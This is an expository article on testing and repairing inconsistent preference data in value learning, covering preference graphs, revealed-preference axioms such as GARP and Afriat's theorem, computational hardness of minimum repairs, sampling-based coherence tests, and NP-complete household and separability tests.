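# Testing and repairing inconsistent preferences in value learning: the limits set by computational complexity

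## Preference data, coherence and computational hardness

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their choices, comparisons or other behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. The usual goal is to learn a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person likes more. Often no utility function fits real data exactly. For example, if someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, no assignment of numbers can reproduce those preferences. Developers then have to find such contradictions and decide what to do about them. Parts of this work are fast even on millions of records, but others involve problems that nobody has found a fast general method for, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

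Preference data are coherent when a single utility function could have produced them. This requirement is weak because it allows a person to rank poison above bread and does not constrain how they weigh risks. For gambles, economists use a stronger requirement, expected utility, under which the value of a gamble is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

### Comparisons, purchases and rankings

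The simplest preference data are pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. Companies that train chatbots collect them in bulk by showing a rater two answers to the same request and recording which she likes better. A comparison is quick to give, but a rater who makes hundreds of them cannot remember them all, and the procedure doesn't prevent her from preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

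Economists have mostly worked with purchases at given prices, inferring a buyer's preferences from what she bought and what else she could have afforded. Suppose bread costs 1 and wine costs 2, and a shopper buys one loaf and two bottles for 5. Two loaves and one bottle would have cost her only 4, so if she wants more rather than less, she prefers the basket she took. A week later bread costs 2 and wine costs 1. She buys two loaves and one bottle, again for 5, although one loaf and two bottles would have cost 4. By the same reasoning, she now prefers the other basket, so no single utility function accounts for both trips.

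A ranking orders a list of options from best to worst. It is a compact form of data, since a ranking of $n$ options contains $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or ten for five options. One complete ranking cannot contradict itself, because the positions in the list can serve as utility numbers. A second ranking of the same options, from the same person on a different day or from somebody else, can contradict the first. With several people, majority preferences can form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even when each person's preferences are coherent.

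### The preference graph

All three kinds of data can be drawn as a preference graph, which has a point for each option and an arrow from the preferred option to the other. For purchases, the points are the observed choices, and an arrow runs from one basket to another that the buyer could have afforded at the time. A ranking gives an arrow from each option to every option below it. A cycle is a chain of arrows that returns to its start.

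A finite set of strict preferences (no ties) is coherent, meaning that some utility function fits it, if and only if its graph has no cycle. One direction is easy to prove. If a utility function fits the data, every arrow runs from an option with higher utility to one with lower utility, so following the arrows can never lead back to the starting option.

For the other half, we start at any option in a graph without cycles and repeatedly step backwards along an arrow, each time to an option the person prefers. With finitely many options, the walk must either stop or return to an option it has visited. A return would mean a cycle, so the walk stops, at an option with no arrow pointing into it. We give that option the highest number, delete it and its arrows, and repeat the process on what remains, assigning a lower number each time. Every option ends up with a lower number than anything the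 person prefers to it, as a utility function requires.

When the data don't rank two options, the construction can give either one the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 5, 4, 3 and 100, 2, 1 express the same preferences. The restriction to finite sets matters because preferences over infinitely many options can be free of cycles and still fit no utility function. If the data include ties, a utility function can fit a cycle made up entirely of ties, but not one that contains a strict preference.

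Consider one person who has judged five answers to the same question, labelled A to E, two at a time. Her ten judgments are:

Suppose someone prefers A to B and D; B to C, D and E; C to A, D and E; D to E; and E to A.

She has compared every pair exactly once, without ties, which makes her preference graph a tournament. Her first three judgments form a cycle, so no utility function fits all ten. A repair deletes or reverses judgments until those that remain are coherent, and a minimum repair changes as few as possible. These ten judgments have several minimum repairs, which do not all lead to the same best answer.

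### How the work grows

Five answers have only 120 possible orderings, so it is easy to check them all and find the ones that contradict the fewest judgments. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of answers grows.

| Options | Pairs to compare | Sets of options | Possible orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 3.6 million |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
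| 40 | 780 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 8.2 × 10⁴⁷ |

A computer that tried a billion orderings a second would need about 77 years to try every ordering of twenty options. A faster method builds the best ordering of a large set from the best orderings of smaller sets, so its work grows with the number of sets rather than the number of orderings. This makes twenty options easy, but the number of sets still doubles with each new option.

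Complexity theory sorts problems by this kind of growth. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves, such as whether a graph has a cycle. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the example of a Sudoku, which can be painstaking to fill in but takes seconds to check. An example from preference data is whether some ordering of a hundred options contradicts at most thirty of the recorded judgments. Anyone who has such an ordering can prove that the answer is yes by counting the judgments it contradicts. Every problem in P is also in NP,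 and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can quickly check a proposed group, which takes 44,850 look-ups, one per pair. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every set of 300 users.

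The evidence that such problems are hard comes from reductions, which are fast translations of one problem into another that preserve the answer. The standard starting point is 3-SAT, which Dias and Lima (2026) describe in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* as a puzzle about on/off switches. Each rule lists up to three switches with a position for each, such as switch 4 on, switch 7 off and switch 9 on. A setting of the switches obeys the rule if at least one of the listed switches is in its listed position. The question is whether some setting obeys every rule.

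A puzzle with $m$ rules can be turned into a question about friends by creating one user for each way of satisfying each rule, so the rule about switches 4, 7 and 9 gets three users. Two users are friends if they come from different rules and do not need the same switch in opposite positions. A group of $m$ mutual friends then contains one way of satisfying each rule, with no clashes, so it gives a setting that obeys all the rules. Conversely, any such setting gives a group of $m$ mutual friends. A fast way to find these groups would therefore be a fast way to solve 3-SAT. Showing that a new problem is hard requires translating a known hard problem into the new one, rather than the reverse.

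A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in this way, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. According to Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity, tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in this sense, including three-colouring a map and finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. A fast method for any one would therefore yield fast methods for all. Optimisation problems can also be called NP-hard. Finding a minimum repair, for example, is not a yes-or-no question, but a fast method for it would also answer the yes-or-no version about thirty judgments.

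PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, since a program can try the candidate proofs one after another and reuse the same memory for each. Typical PSPACE problems resemble deciding whether White can force a win in a game of limited length. White needs a first move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a further move, and so on until White wins. A winning strategy has to cover all the replies, so it is usually far too long to write down and check. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in PSPACE, and researchers expect such problems to be harder than NP-complete ones.

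### Settling for nearly the best

When finding an exact answer takes too much computation, an algorithm can find an approximate one instead. Its approximation ratio is the largest factor by which its answer can be worse than the best one. A repair algorithm with ratio 2 never changes more than twice as many judgments as a minimum repair does. It may do much better on most inputs, but the ratio does not measure that.

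An approximation scheme goes further by providing a polynomial-time algorithm for each margin of error, so the user can ask for an answer within 10% of the best, or within 1%. However, the running time can rise steeply as the margin shrinks. A scheme that takes $n^{1/\varepsilon}$ steps for a margin of $\varepsilon$ needs $n^{10}$ steps at 10% and $n^{100}$ at 1%. Both are polynomials, but the second is too slow for any useful data set.

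Approximation can be NP-hard too, but for a long time there were gaps between the guarantees that known algorithms achieved and those that had been proved NP-hard. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) lists some of these gaps. One is for Max-Cut, the task of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A polynomial-time algorithm guarantees about 0.878 of the best possible number of links, while the best direct proof of NP-hardness applied only to guarantees above 16/17, or about 0.941. Another is for finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. Algorithms can find a set at most twice the minimum size, while the proofs covered only ratios below $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. For guarantees within these gaps, nobody could find a polynomial-time algorithm or prove NP-hardness. Subhash Khot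 introduced the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002 to make progress on problems like these.

### The reach of a hardness result

If P and NP differ, an NP-hardness proof rules out only algorithms that are both exact and fast on every input, however large. It doesn't show that any single input is hard. For example, finding a minimum repair of a tournament is NP-hard, but we can find one for the five answers by checking all 120 possible rankings.

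NP-hardness also doesn't show that typical inputs are hard. The proofs construct hard cases by translating problems like 3-SAT, and there is little reason to expect these cases to resemble data from a rater who is mostly consistent but makes occasional mistakes. Fortnow argues on the blog Computational Complexity that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about, and that even if P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use. However, relying on typical-case speed means giving up a guarantee for every input, which may matter if an opponent can choose what goes into the data.

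Special cases of a hard problem need their own analysis. Deciding whether a map can be coloured so that neighbouring countries always differ is NP-complete with three colours but easy with two, because the colour of one country determines the colours of its neighbours, which determine the colours of theirs. Similarly, a proof that repair is hard for arbitrary preference graphs does not by itself show that it is hard for tournaments, although an algorithm that works for arbitrary graphs also works for tournaments.

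### Where the assumptions stand

Hardness results are conditional because nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack fast algorithms. They take the form "no fast algorithm exists unless some widely held assumption fails". Two of the most widely used assumptions changed status in opposite directions in October 2026.

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns a labelling problem called a unique game. Each point of a network gets one of a fixed set of labels, and each link has a rule by which the label at either end determines the label at the other. Colouring a map with two colours is an example, because each border forces its two countries to differ. If some labelling satisfies every rule, it is easy to find one by trying each label at a starting point and following the rules from there. The problem becomes difficult when the best labelling satisfies nearly all the rules but not all of them.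 *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) defines the value of a game as the largest fraction of rules that any labelling satisfies. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to tell games with a value close to 1 from games with a value close to 0.

OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), it comes with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) gives the exact statement: for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and ½, there is a fixed set of labels and a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT that turns every satisfiable formula into a unique game of value at least $1-\varepsilon$ and every unsatisfiable one into a unique game of value at most $\delta$. Since the reduction starts from 3-SAT, the hardness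 depends only on P ≠ NP, and the same now holds for every theorem that assumed the conjecture. For Max-Cut, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the existing guarantee of 0.878 of the optimum unless P = NP. Some of the strongest limits on approximately repairing preference data also assumed the conjecture, so they too now depend only on P ≠ NP.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT. P ≠ NP would still allow an algorithm that takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps on $n$ true/false variables. With 10,000 variables, that is $2^{100}$ steps, compared with $2^{10{,}000}$ for trying every assignment. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Researchers then used reductions to derive lower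 bounds for hundreds of other problems from this conjecture.

In late October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that breaks the bound, and Anthropic followed with a paper of its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

times a polynomial. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, though only just. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of the refutation in 18 pages, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

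Because the hypothesis is false, lower bounds that assumed it have lost their support, though Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that they may still be true. The new algorithm does not improve on existing methods for the travelling-salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

At least one of the old lower bounds no longer holds, the one for Cluster Editing, a problem related to preference repair. In Cluster Editing the data record which items belong together, and the task is to change at most $k$ of these judgments so that the items divide into disjoint groups. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm could solve it in time $2^{o(k)}$, ignoring a polynomial factor in the number of items, and for more than a decade the fastest one took about $1.62^k$. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to turn any algorithm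 for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing, and applying this to the new algorithms gives a running time that the old bound ruled out, although the problem remains NP-hard.

Many other bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, and the new algorithms are far slower than that. ETH ruled out $2^{o(n)}$ steps for three-colouring a network, while the 1990 hypothesis rules out $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$, which is nearly as good for most purposes. Bounds that depended on finer distinctions are less secure. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that many questions of optimality are open again, including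 how fast the running time of certain approximation schemes must grow as the margin of error shrinks.

None of this makes any actual computation faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the refutation's own parameters that the version of the algorithm with the best bound is just exhaustive search, trying every setting, on all inputs with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That includes every input that any computer could hold. Dias and Lima examined the constant hidden in the formula above. If that constant were 3, a puzzle would need about $10^{126}$ switches before the general bound beat exhaustive search, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Someone who has to repair forty thousand comparisons this year can ignore the refutation, except when reading older papers.

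P versus NP itself was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. The closest result so far is a proof of its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one on 23 November. It shows that circuits built only from additions, multiplications and constants must grow faster than any polynomial to compute the permanent, a function of a matrix. It does not settle the question for ordinary algorithms. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the algebraic result.

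These are high numbers for an unproved statement, and the grounds for them are partly sociological. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) gives two, the web of reductions and people's long failure to find fast algorithms, and observes that neither identifies the obstacle. Similar experience supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It also supported the belief that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes essentially $n^2$ steps, until Alman and Vassilevska Williams found a method that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ for integers of moderate size. Still, a slightly smaller exponent is far from a polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT, and P ≠ NP could survive much larger algorithmic improvements than the assumptions that failed.

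Fortnow does not expect to see a proof that settles whether P = NP in his lifetime, by human or machine. In a late November post that Basu and Sabin quote, Aaronson wrote that he now feels one is "not far". For people who work with preference data, a proof that P ≠ NP would only remove the condition "unless P = NP" from theorems they already treat as true, while a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would make minimum repairs fast to compute.

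## Testing whether recorded choices are coherent

Checking whether preference data are coherent takes much less computation than repairing them. Comparisons can be checked in one pass through the data, and there are also polynomial-time tests for purchases and choices between lotteries. However, passing a test can be very weak evidence of coherence, because some ways of collecting data make it almost impossible for a contradiction to appear.

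### Comparisons

The proof that strict preferences without cycles are coherent also gives an algorithm, which keeps removing options that nothing beats. To do this quickly, the computer counts how many comparisons each option lost and lists the options with no losses. It takes an option off the list, ranks it next, and subtracts one loss from every option it beat. Any option whose count reaches zero joins the list. If every option is ranked, the data are coherent. If the list runs out before then, the remaining options contain a cycle.

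The algorithm places each option at most once and subtracts at most once per comparison, so its running time is proportional to the number of options plus the number of comparisons. An ordinary laptop can check millions of comparisons in seconds.

With the five answers A to E, the algorithm stops at once because every answer has at least one loss. A lost to C and E, B lost to A, C lost to B, D lost to A, B and C, and E lost to B, C and D. To find a cycle, we can start at any remaining answer and repeatedly move to one that beat the current answer. From D we can go to A, then C, then B, then back to A, which completes a cycle. With $n$ options, this walk must revisit an option within $n$ steps.

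An option can be left over without being part of any contradiction. If a sixth answer, F, had lost to all the others, the algorithm would never place it, although F is on no cycle. To locate the contradictions, we can divide the graph into strongly connected components, which are the largest groups in which a chain of arrows leads from every option to every other. Robert Tarjan's algorithm finds them in linear time. An arrow lies on a cycle exactly when both its ends are in the same component. Here A through E form one component and F forms another. If we draw each tie as a pair of arrows in opposite directions, components can handle ties too. The data are then coherent if no strict preference lies inside a component.

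### Purchases

Let $p^t$ be the prices on trip $t$ and $x^t$ the basket the person bought, so $p^t \cdot x^s$ is what basket $x^s$ would have cost on trip $t$. Basket $x^t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x^s$ if $p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x^s$, meaning the person could have afforded $x^s$ when she bought $x^t$. The preference is strict if $x^s$ would have cost less, since she could have bought it and had money left for something more. The first basket in a chain of direct preferences is indirectly revealed preferred to the last.

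Economists use three conditions of this kind. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) forbids two different baskets from being directly revealed preferred to each other. The strong axiom (SARP) forbids cycles of any length among different baskets. The generalized axiom (GARP) forbids only cycles that contain at least one strict preference.

WARP can miss contradictions that involve three or more purchases. Suppose someone makes three trips and buys a different basket of three goods each time:

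| Prices | Basket bought | Cost of (1,2,0) | Cost of (0,1,2) | Cost of (2,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1,1) | (1,2,0) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| (1,2,1) | (0,1,2) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| (1,1,2) | (2,0,1) | 3 | 5 | 4 |

On each trip she could have afforded just one of the other two baskets. No two baskets are revealed preferred to each other, so the data satisfy WARP. But the first basket is preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, which violates SARP and GARP.

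Unlike SARP, GARP allows a person to be indifferent between the baskets she chooses. If two goods each cost 1, and she buys (1,2) one day and (2,1) the next, each basket is directly revealed preferred to the other, but not strictly. The purchases satisfy GARP, because she may like the two baskets equally, but they violate SARP. According to *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), SARP is the right condition for a person who has a single best basket for every budget.

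Like the shopper with the bread and wine, a person who buys (4,1) at prices (2,1) and (1,4) at prices (1,2) violates all three axioms. Each basket cost her 9 when the other would have cost 6, so each is strictly revealed preferred to the other. Inferring a strict preference assumes that she could have used the 3 she would have saved. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that someone who maximises utility can violate GARP if every good comes only in whole units, because the leftover money may not be enough to buy anything.

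It is easy to see that a person who maximises utility and always wants more will satisfy GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. His theorem needs one assumption about the utility function, because a function that gives every basket the same number fits any purchases at all. The assumption is local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any basket there is another that the person likes better. For a finite set of purchases, the theorem states that four conditions are equivalent:

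1. Some locally non-satiated utility function fits the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of trips $s$ and $t$,
$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the purchases.

In the third condition, $u^t$ is the utility of basket $t$ and $\lambda^t$ is the value of an extra unit of money on that trip. For the two purchases above, the inequalities are $u^2 \le u^1 - 3\lambda^1$ and $u^1 \le u^2 - 3\lambda^2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -3(\lambda^1 + \lambda^2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive.

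When the inequalities do have a solution, it gives us a utility function directly:

$$U(x) = \min_t \left[\, u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \,\right].$$

The inequalities guarantee that $U(x^t) = u^t$. If the person could have afforded some other basket $x$ on trip $t$, then $p^t \cdot (x - x^t)$ is zero or negative, so $U(x)$ is at most $u^t$ and she had no better choice. $U$ is also concave, so purchases at fixed prices that fit some non-satiated utility function also fit a concave one. Such purchases therefore can't refute a learner's assumption that utility is concave.

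The third condition can be tested in polynomial time with a linear program, which finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Working with the graph is faster. The usual method, which Hal Varian introduced in 1982, works out every indirect preference and then looks for a strict preference in the opposite direction. A straightforward version takes about $n^3$ steps for $n$ purchases. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, reduced this to about $n^2$. Their algorithm draws an arrow for each direct preference, finds the graph's strongly connected components, and reports a violation if any component contains a strict arrow. In the two-purchase example, strict arrows run both ways between the baskets, so the baskets form one component and the data fail the test.

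For 10,000 purchases, at a billion steps a second, a test that takes $n^2$ steps finishes in a tenth of a second, while one that takes $n^3$ steps needs about 17 minutes. Talla Nobibon and colleagues also proved that no algorithm of a broad class can test any of the three axioms in fewer than about $n \log n$ steps. Their proof turns a list of numbers into purchases that contradict each other exactly when some number appears twice, and checking a list for repeats is known to take at least that many steps for algorithms of this class.

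### Choices between lotteries

Checking for cycles is not enough to test whether choices are consistent with expected utility. Suppose someone prefers \$30 for certain to an 80% chance of \$45, and also prefers a 20% chance of \$45 to a 25% chance of \$30. The two choices involve four different lotteries, so the preference graph has two separate arrows and no cycle. Some utility function over lotteries fits these choices, but no expected utility function does.

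To show this, we treat the utility of each prize as an unknown. If a person chooses lottery $P$ over lottery $Q$, and the two give prize $i$ with probabilities $P_i$ and $Q_i$, expected utility requires

$$\sum_i (P_i - Q_i)\, u_i > 0.$$

The probabilities are known, so this is a linear inequality in the utilities. Each recorded choice gives one such inequality, and the data fit expected utility exactly when some set of utilities satisfies them all. Linear programming does not allow strict inequalities, but we can replace "greater than 0" with "at least 1", because multiplying every utility by a large enough constant raises every positive difference to at least 1. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) uses the same substitution for purchases.

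In the example, we can set the utility of getting nothing to 0. The first choice then requires $u_{30} > 0.8\,u_{45}$, and the second requires $0.2\,u_{45} > 0.25\,u_{30}$. Multiplying the second inequality by four gives $0.8\,u_{45} > u_{30}$, which contradicts the first. Whenever a linear program of this kind has no solution, some set of weights, here 1 and 4, makes the inequalities add up to a contradiction. The choices with positive weights conflict, like the comparisons in a cycle.

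The linear program stays small, since a thousand choices among lotteries with ten possible prizes give ten unknowns and a thousand inequalities. Investors need a different test because they choose from a continuous range of portfolios at market prices. *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2014) derives three such tests, one modelled on SARP. If the person's beliefs about the probabilities are also unknown, the inequalities contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear. Some tests that involve such products are NP-hard.

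### What a pass is worth

A cycle can only appear among comparisons that raters have made. If a rater has compared A with B and B with C but never A with C, her answers can't form a cycle. If chatbot raters compare only one pair of answers per prompt, the preference graph consists of separate arrows, so the data will pass a test for cycles no matter how many comparisons it contains, even if the raters chose at random.

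The power of a test is the probability that it rejects data from someone who is not following any utility function. For comparisons, a rater who flips coins is a convenient benchmark. If she compares every pair among $n$ answers once, all $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ outcomes are equally likely and $n!$ of them are coherent, which gives the following powers:

| Answers per prompt | Comparisons | Chance that coin flips produce a cycle |
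|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 88.3% |
| 6 | 15 | 97.8% |

Even groups of three are enough to detect random choices if there are many prompts. Someone who chooses by coin flip gets through twenty such prompts without a cycle about once in 300 attempts. Asking the same question twice also helps, since that person will contradict themselves half the time.

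A rater who is mostly careful is harder to catch. Suppose she has a true ranking of three answers but gets each comparison wrong 10% of the time, independently. The chance of at least one mistake in the three comparisons is 27%, but the chance of a cycle is only 9%. About two thirds of the groups that contain a mistake therefore pass the test, because the mistakes produce a ranking that is coherent but wrong.

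*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced the standard benchmark for purchases, a buyer who spends her whole budget but divides it among the goods at random, with every division equally likely. *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2019) explains how to calculate a test's power against this buyer. A computer draws random budget shares for each trip, converts them into quantities at that trip's prices, and tests the resulting purchases for GARP. After many repetitions, the fraction that fail is the power. *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests* (Aizcorbe, 1991) gives fairly simple formulas for a lower bound on this power.

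In the two-purchase example, the buyer has a budget of 9 on each trip and violates GARP only if she spends more than two thirds of it on the more expensive good both times. A random buyer does this with probability 1/3 on each trip, so the power is 1/9. The buyer in the example did violate GARP, which is informative, but we would have learned almost nothing if she had passed, because random buyers pass eight times out of nine.

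The test's power depends on how the budgets overlap. If a person's income grows while relative prices stay the same, she can afford her earlier baskets in later years but could not have afforded her later baskets in earlier years, so her choices cannot form a cycle. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) cite this in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* as a reason GARP can be a weak test of annual spending data, where incomes tend to rise and relative prices are fairly stable. In an experiment, the researcher can avoid this problem by choosing budgets that cross.

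Crossing budgets help only if they cross near the baskets people choose. Andreoni and colleagues argue that a test can have high power against random buyers and still be unlikely to detect inconsistency in real people whose choices lie far from the crossing points. Economists have also criticised the random buyer as too naive to be an interesting alternative. Hjertstrand therefore randomises only part of the spending and leaves the rest as observed, which shows how quickly violations appear as choices become noisier. Another remedy is to build artificial buyers by drawing each purchase from the choices different participants made with the same budget.

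Results from laboratory experiments are hard to compare for this reason. In one that Andreoni and colleagues review, 57% of participants violated GARP over ten budgets and eight goods. In another, with five budgets for six varieties of orange juice, 30% did. The difference could reflect the people, the goods or the number of chances to violate GARP. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a measure called predictive success, which subtracts the pass rate of random buyers from the observed pass rate. If 95% of people passed the two-purchase test, its predictive success would be only about 0.06, because 89% of random buyers would pass too.

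### Testing by sampling

Someone who cannot ask about every pair might ask about a sample and look for cycles there, but the test's ability to find them depends heavily on which pairs are sampled. With 1,000 options and 190 questions about randomly chosen pairs, there is about a 99% chance that the pairs form no closed loop, in which case no answers could produce a cycle. If the 190 questions instead covered every pair among 20 options, answers chosen by coin flip would almost certainly contain a cycle.

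A small sample cannot reliably reveal a single cycle in a large data set. Chen, Randolph and colleagues (2019) call this a needle-in-a-haystack problem in *A Lower Bound on Cycle-Finding in Sparse Digraphs*. If a million options contain one short cycle and no other arrows, an algorithm must examine a constant fraction of the options to have a good chance of finding it. Researchers therefore require only that the algorithm accept coherent data and reject data that are far from coherent, each with probability at least 2/3. For data between these two cases, it may give either answer.

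Bender and Ron (2002), in *Testing Properties of Directed Graphs*, studied this problem for two kinds of graph. In a dense graph, a large share of all pairs have an arrow between them, and the algorithm can ask about any pair. The graph counts as far from coherent if making it coherent requires changing at least $\varepsilon n^2$ entries in the table of all pairs. Their algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, however many options there are. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is on the order of ten thousand queries.

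The test picks options at random, checks the recorded choice between every pair of them, and rejects the data if a cycle appears. It never rejects coherent data. The lecture slides *Sublinear Algorithms*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, outline why it detects data that are far from coherent. A ranking can be built from the bottom up by repeatedly placing the option with the fewest wins over those still unplaced, and deleting those wins. If every option had few wins when its turn came, a small number of deletions would make the data coherent, so the data would not be far from coherent. When the data are far from coherent, there must therefore be some point at which a large group remains and every option in it beats a substantial share of the others. In a big enough random sample from this group, every option probably beats another sampled option. Following these wins from option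 to option then never reaches a dead end, so it must eventually return to an earlier option and complete a cycle.

In a sparse graph, each option appears in only a few comparisons, as in most large collections of ratings. Bender and Ron considered algorithms that can look up which options a given option beat, but not which options beat it. A graph counts as far from coherent here if a repair must delete some fixed fraction of the possible arrows. They proved that the number of queries must grow at least as fast as $n^{1/3}$. An algorithm that must find an actual cycle needs at least about $\sqrt{n}$ queries, because with fewer it will probably never see the same option twice. Chen and colleagues raised this second bound to about $n^{5/9}$ with graphs that place the cycles among regions that have none. A search that starts on a cycle soon enters one of these regions and cannot get back.

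Czumaj, Peng and Wang (2026) nearly settled the question in *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity*. They showed that for any exponent $c$ below 1, such as 0.99, there is a fixed distance from coherence at which every algorithm needs at least about $n^c$ queries, even if it can reject on statistical evidence without finding a cycle. A slightly sublinear algorithm may still exist for any particular distance, but nobody has found one. Algorithms that have to find a cycle still need about $\sqrt{n}$ queries even if they can look up losses as well as wins.

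These limits hardly matter if the comparisons are already recorded, since the exact test runs on the whole file in linear time. Sampling is most useful when each query means asking a paid rater a new question. The rater can compare any two options, so a researcher can use the dense method and ask about every pair in a small random group.

Real raters make mistakes, so a researcher may want a test that accepts nearly coherent data and rejects only data that are far from coherent. For sparse graphs, this is even harder. Yoshida (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity in the Unidirectional Bounded-Degree Model* that such a test can take a number of queries proportional to $n$. The proof works by translating the problem of colouring a network with three colours into this testing problem. Czumaj and colleagues found a flaw in another proof in the paper, but they accept this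 result.

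## Cases where the test itself is intractable

The tests for comparisons, purchases and lotteries are fast because the data contain everything the tests need. Deciding whether data are coherent can be NP-complete or worse when choices depend on something nobody recorded, such as who in a household ate what, or when a short list of rules or probabilities describes an enormous number of possibilities.

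### Households

A couple who share a shopping account can violate GARP, the condition for purchases to fit a single utility function, even if each of them has coherent preferences. *Revealed preference tests of collectively rational consumption behavior* (Talla Nobibon, Cherchye and colleagues, 2015) studies a weaker condition for couples, called 2-GARP. A couple's purchases satisfy 2-GARP if every basket can be divided between the two members so that each member's shares, taken over all the shopping trips, satisfy GARP.

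Any two trips pass this test, because one member could have consumed everything from the first trip and the other everything from the second. Three trips can fail it. For example, suppose a shop sells three goods, and on each trip a different one costs 3 while the other two cost 1. Each time, the couple buys one unit of the expensive good and nothing else. However they divide the three units, one member gets at least half of each of two units. On each of those two trips, her share cost at least 1.5, while her share from the other trip would have cost at most 1. She therefore strictly prefers each share to the other, which violates GARP.

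Checking one proposed division is fast, but there are infinitely many divisions. Talla Nobibon and colleagues proved that testing 2-GARP is NP-complete. An exact test can search over the members' preferences instead. For each member and each ordered pair of trips, a yes-or-no variable records whether she prefers her share from the first trip to her share from the second. Once these variables are fixed, the remaining conditions on the shares are linear. With 100 trips there are 19,800 variables. Talla Nobibon and colleagues found more compact formulations that work for up to about 100 to 150 trips, far fewer than an ordinary GARP test can handle. For larger data sets they used simulated annealing, a randomised search that can find a valid division but cannot prove that none exists.

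All this computation may reveal little, because most data sets pass when only the household's totals are known. Recording who consumed some of the goods, such as clothing, helps, and then data from just two shopping trips can fail the test. If the data show who consumed everything, the problem reduces to two ordinary GARP tests.

### Separability and ideal points

Even for a single buyer, testing can become hard if we assume more about her utility function. Her preferences are separable if, for example, her ranking of meals does not depend on which clothes she owns, so we can study her food purchases on their own. *Testing for separability is hard* (Echenique, 2014) proves that deciding whether purchases fit separable preferences is NP-complete. Echenique argues that this explains why economists assume separability but almost never test it.

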